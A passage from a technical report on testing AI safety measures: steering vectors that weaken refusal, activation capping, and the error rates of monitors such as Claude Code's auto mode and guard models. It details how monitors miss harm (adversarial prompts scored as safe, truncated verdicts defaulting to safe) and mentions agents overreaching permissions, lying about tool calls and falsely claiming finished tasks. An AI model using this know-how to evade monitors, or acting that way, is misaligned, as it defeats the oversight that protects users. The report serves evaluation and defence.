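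A steering vector's alignment with the model's refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success much better. Li and colleagues calculated the refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then measured each steering vector's cosine similarity to that direction, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and fell with vectors that pointed along it. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, the correlation between cosine similarity and attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models. The 3-billion-parameter model did not show this pattern under those prompts (0.15), but it did on plain requests and under the other kind of adversarial prompt. Each correlation rests on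 only nine vectors, but the pattern held in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type.

This suggests a partial remedy, which is to remove the refusal component before using the vector. For a refusal direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

If r is (1, 0) and v is (−2, 3), the corrected vector is (0, 3). It no longer pushes against refusal, and its second component is unchanged.

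The correction reduced the disturbance in all six models, which is good evidence that the refusal component causes some of it. But the reduction was small, mostly 15% to 25% of the original change. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, under the adversarial prompts it was most sensitive to, the average change in attack success fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the component the correction removed.

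Ordinary capability tests would have missed most of this. MMLU scores usually moved by less than 5 points, although one model's moved by 12. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed the same to one decimal place in all four Qwen models under every setting reported. That is odd enough to justify checking whether steering was active during the test.

Steering vectors with purely practical aims can have a similar effect. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to steer three older open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards compliance or towards JSON, a structured data format. Attacks on the models then succeeded more often.

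### Would larger or newer models do better?

Newer or larger models might stay safer under steering. Goyal and Daumé tested four models, all from 2024 and none above 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues went up to 32 billion, still far from the systems that the leading companies now sell. Better refusal training could mean that it takes stronger steering to change a newer model's answer. Llama 3B, which started with the highest jailbreak safety score of Goyal and Daumé's four models, still scored 0.77 after its worst loss, higher than the 0.55 that Llama 8B scored before steering.

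Model size alone doesn't seem to help. Li and colleagues compared Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Under adversarial prompts, the same alignment between a steering vector and the refusal direction was associated with a larger change in attack success as model size increased. They found no clear trend on plain requests. The comparison is rough because they did not scale the vectors to a common length, and longer vectors have a stronger effect.

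Steering requires access to a model's internals, so an outside company can generally use it only on open models. These results are directly relevant to companies running small open models. A developer that steers its own frontier model would have to run the tests itself, since nobody has published comparable ones.

### Steering only when a detector fires

All the vectors above act on every request. Steering every request in the opposite direction, towards refusal, also causes problems. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for side effects, includes such a vector and reports high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worse performance on harmless ones.

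Steering only some requests can limit the damage. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that triggers steering towards refusal. With this detector, the pooled attack success rate was 3.3%. The detector never fired on MMLU or TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, so steering could not affect either score.

Here the control property is answering harmless requests. An early version of the detector fired on 78% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording. Adding hard negatives, harmless examples that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, reduced this to zero. The result is encouraging, but this kind of prompt was used to develop the detector, so the score no longer tests how it handles unfamiliar prompts. Goyal and Daumé similarly worry that tuning a steering vector on known jailbreaks may not protect the model against new ones.

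*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tries to avoid this dependence by training a steering rule on simulated activations instead of real jailbreaks. The rule is designed to have almost no effect on harmless requests. The paper reports consistent protection against six families of jailbreak, none of which were used in training. Results on prompts that were not used to design the intervention are much closer to what a deployer needs.

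### Activation capping

The most substantial counterexample is in *The Assistant Axis*, where Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same questions both as the ordinary assistant and as some of 275 characters, such as a pirate or an oracle. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant to get a direction they call the assistant axis. Models that drift away from the assistant end of this axis are more likely to give harmful answers.

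Their intervention, activation capping, sets a minimum reading along this axis:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (with length 1) and τ is the minimum. If τ is 4, an activation with a value of 6 along v stays as it is, while one with a value of 1 moves up to 4. Adding a vector would shift both by the same amount. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) notes that, in similar methods, choosing a threshold that gives a stronger effect also affects the model's other activations more.

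Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Capping cut harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based adversarial prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four benchmarks, which cover instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. That reduction is relative. Such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time against their unprotected models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a cut of that size.

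This is better evidence than an isolated safety score, and it comes from larger models than the negative results do. It also shows that steering can *increase* safety on adversarial prompts when designed to. But the four benchmarks measure general specificity, and the main text reports no over-refusal test for capping, although in a separate experiment, adding a vector in the same direction slightly increased refusals in some models. Willingness to play harmless characters in fiction would be another natural control property, since capping works by keeping the model close to its ordinary persona. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold using the same evaluations that produced the main result, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

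They did look at changes in the length and subject of a conversation, which most steering research ignores. In conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, and drifted away when it was the user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. In replays of several troubling conversations, capped models stopped encouraging delusions and social isolation. However, the replays used the users' original messages, and real users might have responded differently to the new answers.

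### A change of language

The threshold for capping comes from conversations in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.97, and two in Swahili had a similarity of 0.89, so noise explains little of the difference.

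They then compared the model's ordinary state in each language with the English threshold. Only English was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's average behaviour on ordinary questions, even though it was designed to leave normal conversations alone. The change would tend to be largest in languages with the least text on the web.

Yoo and colleagues measured activations and did not run the cap, so nobody yet knows what users would notice. The push is towards the assistant end and might even make answers safer. When they steered with a vector instead, pushing towards the assistant end reduced harmful assistance from 51% to 23%, averaged over nine languages, and the English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own. The direction seems to transfer across languages much better than the threshold does. (The prompts were machine translations that no person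 had checked.)

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found a similar split between intended effects and side effects. They used English examples to build vectors that make a model bring up a given concept, then tested the vectors in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Judges scored each answer from 0 to 2. With DiffMean on a small Gemma model, the gain in expressing the concept was 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But the loss in relevance to the user's question grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss in fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods tested, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. These are general abilities and not safety behaviours, but the results give testers a reason to check whether side effects grow in other languages even when the intended effect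 holds.

Yang and colleagues also compared steering with writing an instruction into the prompt. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without also having larger side effects overall. Side effects are not always harmful, since weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. A deployer who could get the desired behaviour from an instruction should include that instruction as a test condition.

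### A test protocol

The tester should write down the control properties before seeing any results, to avoid listing only those that happened to survive. For a vector that reduces over-refusal, refusal of harmful requests is the obvious choice. Given what Li and colleagues found, the list for *every* steering vector should include both refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. Calculating the vector's similarity to the refusal direction takes little compute and can reveal likely problems early, but the exception in Li and colleagues' results means that a reassuring value can't replace the test.

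The next step is to choose several kinds of shifted prompt, because each can expose a different weakness. An intervention that reduces over-refusal might be tested with these:

| What changes | Test prompts |
|---|---|
| Wording | Harmful requests from a source that played no part in building or tuning the intervention |
| Language | The same requests in the languages that users speak, checked by fluent speakers |
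| Length | The same requests late in a long conversation |
| Context | The same requests accompanied by an unrelated document or image |
| Adversarial intent | The same requests combined with several families of jailbreak prompt |

Harmless requests should go through the same prompt changes. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding only an unrelated image made one model refuse far more of them, and an intervention could reduce or increase such refusals. The scoring method also needs checking. A judge that works well in English may be unreliable in Swahili, and its mistakes would look like an effect of the intervention.

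The intervention has to keep the same vector, layer, strength and threshold while the prompts change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering under realistic conditions, keeps the steering mechanism fixed in this way. If the developer adjusts the strength for each language, the results won't apply to the product users get unless the product also makes that adjustment.

At least one kind of prompt shift should be withheld from the developer until the design is final. For adversarial prompts, this means holding out whole families of jailbreaks, because new requests that use a familiar jailbreak are a much easier test. If the intervention does badly on the held-out prompts and the developer uses them to repair it, the next version needs a new held-out set.

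For every kind of shift, the tester runs the same prompts with the intervention on and off and fills in the same two-by-two table as for Llama 8B. The change in each column shows how much worse the intervention makes that result. The absolute score with the intervention on also matters because it describes the risk users will face. Averaging across shifts would hide the problem the test is meant to find, so the report should list each shift separately, next to the acceptance margin the deployer declared for it.

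The protocol also applies to interventions other than steering. A guard that only blocks cannot make the model behind it more willing to answer a harmful request, so the tester can concentrate on whether the system stays helpful on shifted but acceptable prompts. The guard can also become less accurate at detecting harm under shift, but that belongs with tests of its error rates. If an operator relies on a guard to catch whatever a steered model lets through, the tester should keep the guard running throughout the comparison and switch only the steering on and off.

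## How often will the monitor be wrong on real traffic?

A monitor's error rates depend partly on the traffic it screens. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions, while an independent test in April 2026 found that it missed 81%. Both figures can be correct because the two tests used very different actions.

### Anthropic's own measurements

The false block rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17% given earlier come from real actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside the company, many of them disguised, and it missed 5.7%. A developer who had tested only on the artificial cases would have seen a lower miss rate, although the two sets also involve different kinds of harm.

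The 52 real actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Overreach that nobody noticed is missing from the set, and the classifier may be worse at catching it. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the classifier's first stage and to decide what text the classifier should read, so the miss rate on new actions of the same kind could be somewhat higher than 17%.

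In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Misses are likely to be more common where users give vague permission.

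### Auto mode against human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers. Each tester did coding tasks in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

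| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This is good evidence that habitual clicking provides little protection. It is weaker evidence about a careful engineer, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and faced no consequences for mistakes. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is judging whether the user consented. Most importantly, the study gives no false block rate for the testers or auto mode, so we can't tell how much acceptable work auto mode would have stopped in addition to making those 937 blocks.

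Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Even careful users might approve that many, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only 1 in 1,000 were harmful.

A comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 found a difference in the same direction as the study. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the sample excludes harmful sessions that the safety systems missed.

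Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic does not say whether the stronger classifier blocks acceptable work more often, and it warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

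The announcement also gives the baseline missing from the prompt-injection test described earlier, in which no attempt succeeded against three models running auto mode. With permission checks bypassed and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent in this test.

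### The independent stress test

Ji and colleagues designed their test around the weakness that Anthropic had described. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope is not. The prompts cover four maintenance jobs: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. According to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, by the AI news outlet Machine Heart, the prompts for each job vary in how specifically the user names the target, how much an action could affect and how risky the environment is.

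The agent took 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 that went beyond what the user had authorised (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Combining Machine Heart's totals with the rates for reviewed actions in Ji et al. gives a fuller breakdown.

| Actions | Reviewed and blocked | Reviewed and allowed | Never reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
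| Acceptable | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |

The unreviewed actions are edits to project files, which auto mode exempts. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 overreaching actions it did review, or 70.3%. The exemption therefore accounts for only about 11 points of the gap between 17% and 81%, and the other 53 points remain when only reviewed actions are counted.

The ambiguous prompts probably account for much of that remainder. The classifier blocked 30% of the overreaching actions it reviewed and 32% of the acceptable ones, so it failed to distinguish between them. Changing how readily it blocks would not obviously help, since it would block more or fewer of both.

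Some of the difference may come from the labels. Ji and colleagues compare each verdict with "oracle ground truth", a known correct answer, but Machine Heart reports that a Claude Opus model judged the actions and people checked its judgments. Sensible people can disagree about what a deliberately vague request authorised, and relabelling an action would change both error rates. The test environment also matters. The agent often edited files because the expected command-line tool was unavailable, which may happen less often on a properly configured machine.

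Auto mode was somewhat better at catching the overreaching actions that could do the most damage, but it still missed most of them. It missed 77.6% of overreaching actions when the request covered the widest range of objects, compared with 94.4% when the request concerned a single object.

### What each figure can support

| Test of auto mode | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 everyday tool calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
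| 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 7% | Not measured |
| 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

Ji and colleagues' test is the only one that measures both rates on the same kind of work. It is a reason not to rely on auto mode when instructions leave the scope open, especially on shared infrastructure. It can't be used to estimate how many dangerous actions get through in a normal week, because nobody knows how often normal requests are this ambiguous. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's figure to the workload.

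The 17% is a better starting point for everyday overreach if the operator's users resemble Anthropic's employees. The 0.4% comes from the same group, and people who work on production databases all day may see more blocks. The 17% and 81% may not describe the current product, because Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since both tests and its August announcement includes no new result for real overreaching actions.

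### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose agents propose one million actions and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The 1 in 1,000 is an assumption for this example. At a 17% miss rate, the monitor flags 830 of the 1,000 harmful actions and misses 170. At a 0.4% false block rate, it also flags 3,996 of the 999,000 acceptable actions. Only 830 of its 4,826 flags are right, or about 17%. (That this matches the miss rate is a coincidence.)

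In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false block rate,

share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The result depends heavily on p, which the monitor can't control.

| Harmful actions | Correct flags per million actions | False flags per million actions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
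| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | About 4,000 | 2% |

When harm is rare, reducing false blocks raises this share much more than reducing misses does. In the middle row, halving the miss rate raises it from 17% to 19%, while halving the false block rate instead raises it to 29%.

The share of flags that are correct in a test set is a poor guide to real traffic, because it depends on how common bad actions are in the test. In Ji and colleagues' test, 27 of 49 blocks (55%) were correct, although the classifier could not tell overreaching actions from acceptable ones. More than half of the actions in the test were overreaching, so blocking at random would also have been correct more than half the time.

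Whether 17% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after each flag. In auto mode, a false block usually makes the agent retry once, and about 4,000 retries in a million actions is a small burden compared with the benefit of stopping 830 harmful ones. If the same 4,826 flags went to a human reviewer, five out of six would be false alarms, and the reviewer might well start dismissing flags.

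A low false-block rate per action also adds up over a session. If a session contains 26 reviewed actions, all acceptable, and each has a 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁶, or about 10%. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is doing real work. That may be right, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. Someone would have to read the denied actions to find out.

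### Finding the misses

Flags are few enough to check easily, but finding misses means searching through everything the monitor allowed. In the one-million-action example, about 995,000 actions are allowed and 170 of them are harmful, so someone reviewing 10,000 allowed actions at random would expect to find fewer than two harmful ones. This difficulty is probably why Anthropic's set of real overreaching actions has only 52 entries.

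If a monitor has two stages, reviewers can find its misses more easily by sampling actions that the first stage flagged and the second released. Auto mode's first stage misses only 6.6% of dangerous actions, so in the example it flags 934 of the 1,000. The second stage then releases 104 of them, along with about 81,000 acceptable actions. A reviewer who sampled 10,000 of these released actions would expect to find about 13 dangerous ones. The first stage misses the other 66, so the operator still needs a random sample of the actions it didn't flag and has to weight the two samples by the amount of traffic each represents.

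### Acceptable work that looks dangerous

An average false block rate can hide a group of users who get blocked often. Suppose 1% of acceptable actions look risky, and the monitor blocks 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The average is 0.4%, the same as Anthropic's figure for auto mode.

Ji and colleagues' test suggests that auto mode has this tendency. According to Machine Heart, auto mode blocked 9.2% of acceptable actions in low-risk environments and 34.8% in high-risk ones. Guards on chat models can behave similarly, as WildGuard did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

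Over-refusal of this kind is hard to avoid in cybersecurity, where a request to attack a system and a request to defend one can look almost the same. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested their Gemini probes separately on "hard negatives", acceptable prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks, and on general traffic unrelated to hacking. An operator can likewise collect acceptable prompts from the professions most likely to trigger the monitor and report the false block rate on them separately. The overall false block rate still needs to be measured on traffic in its natural proportions.

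### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

A guard model's published benchmark score may reflect exposure to the test prompts during training as much as an ability to judge new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections that developers could have used for training. The other 145 were new and often presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research.

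| Guard | Acceptable prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard, the best model on public prompts, scored 57 points lower on the new ones. Young suspects that its training data included some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this.

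The drops in the table overstate how much worse some guards do on new prompts, because the new set has a larger share of harmful prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are acceptable, and most guards get those right, while all but 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. (The paper's counts by source add up to 100 more than its stated total, so the split is approximate.) On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell from about 91% to about 30%, so its drop is real. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its 26-point drop in the table comes from the different mix of prompts.

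Young recommends choosing guards mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. That rule would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, largely because it was already low on the public prompts. It also failed to allow about a third of acceptable prompts. A guard that blocked everything would be 93% accurate on the new prompts, since 135 of the 145 are harmful. The detection rate on new prompts and the false block rate, reported together, are much harder to misread.

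Young expected the new prompts to be difficult, and with only 145 of them, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the results don't predict the miss rate on an operator's own traffic. But they show that a guard with a high public score can still be poor at detection, which is enough reason to test every candidate guard on private prompts.

A guard's accuracy can also depend on the instruction template that accompanies each prompt. Young tried five of the guards with seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1 percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Test results for ShieldGemma-2B with one template could therefore be badly wrong for a system that uses another.

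### Kinds of harm absent from training

With commercial guards, outsiders can't tell which test prompts are new to the guard, because they don't know what was in its training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guards without examples of seven kinds of failure, then testing for those failures. In their benchmark, MOOD, the threshold is set so that the monitor can flag 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind.

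Their 9-billion-parameter guard caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations, but it generalised unevenly to four of the unfamiliar kinds.

| Unfamiliar failure | Guard alone | Guard with two novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant tries to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Assistant hides its use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Assistant writes insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

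A guard can miss a whole category of unsafe conversations. In one guard's training data, every conversation with a tool call was safe. The guard seems to have learned that tool calls are safe in general, so it passed conversations in which the assistant lied about its tool calls.

The novelty detectors look for text unlike the training data, whether or not it seems harmful. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from the average for safe training conversations and takes their usual variation into account. A difference of 5 is unremarkable along a direction where safe conversations usually vary by 10, but very unusual where they vary by 1. The combined score is

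S = S_guard + λ · S_novelty

where λ sets how much novelty counts. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and kept the unfamiliar ones out of that choice.

The two detectors raised average detection from 38.8% to 45.7% with familiar unsafe conversations included, and from 31.3% to 39.2% on the seven unfamiliar kinds alone. The improvement is worthwhile because adding novelty detection to a small guard worked at least as well as making the guard 20 times larger. But even the combined monitor missed most unfamiliar failures. Training on more kinds of failure helped with some of the others, such as scheming, but made little difference to most.

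### Long inputs

A monitor that averages scores over a whole input can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose 20 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt score 5 for harmfulness and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe with a threshold of 0 lets the prompt through. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

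Their solution, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token. For an input whose processed activations are y₁ to yₙ, the score is

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

where each vₕ is a pattern learned in training. For each pattern, the probe finds the token that matches best, then adds up those best scores. In the example, with one pattern, the score would be 5, and the probe would flag the prompt. Taking a maximum could also increase false blocks, since a long acceptable prompt contains more tokens that might score highly by chance. That makes long acceptable traffic a necessary part of the test.

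Kramár and colleagues did include it. They measured nine error rates, with four for false blocks and five for misses, covering short prompts, long prompts, conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks and automated attacks. They set thresholds on short prompts only, so the results on long prompts fairly test how well the thresholds transfer. Combining the probe with a larger model, as described earlier, gave a lower overall error than using either one alone, though the error bars are wide. The new probes did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

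The main results combine false blocks and misses into one weighted score, with false blocks on unrelated traffic counting most. This score is useful for choosing among designs, but an operator needs the separate rates to estimate how many false flags to expect.

### Languages

A threshold set on English conversations can flag far too many safe conversations in another language. Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili and ran the MOOD monitors on them, using thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. A service that blocked flagged conversations would have been almost unusable for Swahili speakers, even though an English-only test would have shown a 1% false block rate.

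Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing average detection. This fix needs little data, but it still leaves Swahili speakers with several times the intended rate, and the operator has to know about the problem to apply it.

The guard without novelty detectors flagged none of the Swahili conversations in MOOD. None of them are harmful, so this result is correct, but a guard that couldn't process Swahili at all could get the same result. A language test therefore needs both harmful and acceptable examples. Error rates for a language that is rare in the operator's traffic will barely affect the overall average, so the operator has to report them separately.

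### Noticing when traffic changes

Error rates measured before launch can become outdated without any visible sign, because nobody labels most live traffic. An operator can still watch the distribution of the monitor's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

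D = maxₓ |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of reference scores and 70% of recent scores are at or below 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 25 percentage points. D is the largest gap at any score, and an alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold.

Leong ran 800 simulations with four classifiers and five kinds of changed traffic. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm went off about 40 requests after the change on average. All the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

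That result is only partly reassuring, because the reference traffic was harmless and the changed traffic was mostly harmful. The alarm detected a sudden, large increase in harmful prompts, and the simulations did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. Smaller changes were harder to detect. In one simulation, this method detected the change 80% of the time only when changed prompts made up at least 20% of the traffic. Another method detected a 4% share but needed about 930 requests.

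A successful attack can also leave the scores looking normal. When Leong used prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers into scoring them as safe, the alarm on that classifier failed in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing its scores with those of a second classifier worked better, and the best single comparison flagged 46 of 49 such prompts. The samples were small, but they are a reason not to treat a quiet alarm as proof that the monitor still works.

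Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also caused false alarms. Leong calibrated the alarm on one kind of harmless traffic, then tested it on a harmless mixture that included general chat, code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The test covered only one classifier. To remedy this problem, the reference sample should contain the same mixture of work that the live system handles.

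### When the monitor gives no verdict

Some monitors are reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. If the operator limits the number of tokens to save money or time, the model can run out before reaching a verdict. It then returns an empty reply, and the software may record a default score as if the monitor had made a decision.

With a limit of 16 tokens, Leong got no valid scores from o3, o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100 attempts each. If the default score means "safe", such a monitor has a false block rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%. A team that tracked only user complaints would not notice the failure, because the monitor never blocks anything.

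A token limit that works on harmless prompts may still be too low for harmful ones. On o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at about 46 tokens, while it took about 117 tokens for half of the harmful prompts with adversarial text attached to get one. Leong has withdrawn an earlier estimate of 154. An operator who tested a limit of 80 on harmless prompts would see mostly valid scores, but most of the adversarial prompts would not get one at that limit. The comparison covers one model and doesn't separate harmfulness from prompt length, so the exact limits won't carry over to other monitors.

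Missing verdicts can distort a comparison by making a guard look much better than it is. In Young's tests, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged only 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so presumably produced replies that the software could not read as a verdict. In some cases, the guard answered the prompt as if it were a chatbot. If the system lets a prompt through whenever the verdict is missing, the true miss rate is about 50%, not 12.5%.

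Blocking those prompts instead would bring the miss rate back to 12.5%, but some acceptable prompts also get no verdict. This guard wrongly flagged 25.7% of acceptable prompts and correctly allowed 65.7%, which leaves about 9% without a clear verdict. Blocking those too would raise the false block rate to about 34%. Testers should keep every empty, late or unreadable reply in the totals, counting it as a miss if the deployed system then lets a harmful action go ahead and as a false block if it stops an acceptable one.

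## Does the correction step make the result safer?

Two systems can use the same monitor at the same threshold and still release different amounts of harmful output, because they respond differently to its flags.

### Five ways to respond to a flag

| Correction | What happens after a flag | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The system returns a fixed refusal or cancels the action | A false flag costs the user the whole answer, or leaves an agent's job half done |
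| Rewrite | A model edits the request or the draft answer | The edit removes useful content, changes the meaning or leaves the harm in |
| Regenerate | The model writes a new draft | The new draft is harmful too, and the monitor may miss it this time |
| Redirect | The system offers a safer answer or action | The substitute is no use to the user, or the agent reaches the same harmful result by another route |
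| Hand over | A person decides | The person answers too late, or approves out of habit |

Blocking a chat reply is the most predictable correction, because it replaces the reply with a fixed refusal. A rewritten or regenerated answer is new text, so it needs its own check.

A rewrite can be safe but no longer match what the user wanted. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a guard that finds the words most responsible for an unsafe verdict, hides them and fills the gaps with safer ones. The guard changed a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world into one for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe". That would count as a success in a safety score, but a novelist who wanted a plot would get an answer to a different question, perhaps without knowing why.

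Sending flagged cases to human reviewers works only if enough of those cases are real problems. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a small detector for agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When the detector sent the most suspicious 10% of runs to reviewers, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of the cases they received were false alarms. The test covered failed tasks rather than harmful ones, and for rarer harms the share of false alarms would probably be larger, as in the earlier example of one million agent actions.

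### One monitor, several outcomes

In a hypothetical example, half of the model's drafts for a prompt are harmful. The monitor misses 10% of the harmful drafts and never flags an acceptable one. Of every 100 drafts, 50 are acceptable, 45 are harmful and flagged, and 5 are harmful and missed.

If the system blocks flagged drafts, 5% of requests end in a harmful answer. If it instead regenerates until a draft passes the monitor, every request ends in a draft that passed, and 5 of every 55 such drafts, or about 9%, are harmful. Regenerating therefore nearly doubles the rate of harmful answers, even though the monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

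In general, if h is the share of drafts that are harmful and m is the miss rate, blocking releases harm in hm of requests and unlimited regeneration releases it in

hm / (1 − h + hm)

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same expression for wrong maths solutions that get past a faulty checker.

The benefit of regeneration is that it gives an acceptable answer to 91% of requests, compared with 50% for blocking. Of the answers users receive, 9% are harmful under either design. Counting harm per released answer would therefore show no difference between the two, so testers have to count it per request.

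A system can also stop after a fixed number of drafts and block.

| Drafts allowed | Harmful answer | Acceptable answer | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 72.5% | 20.3% |
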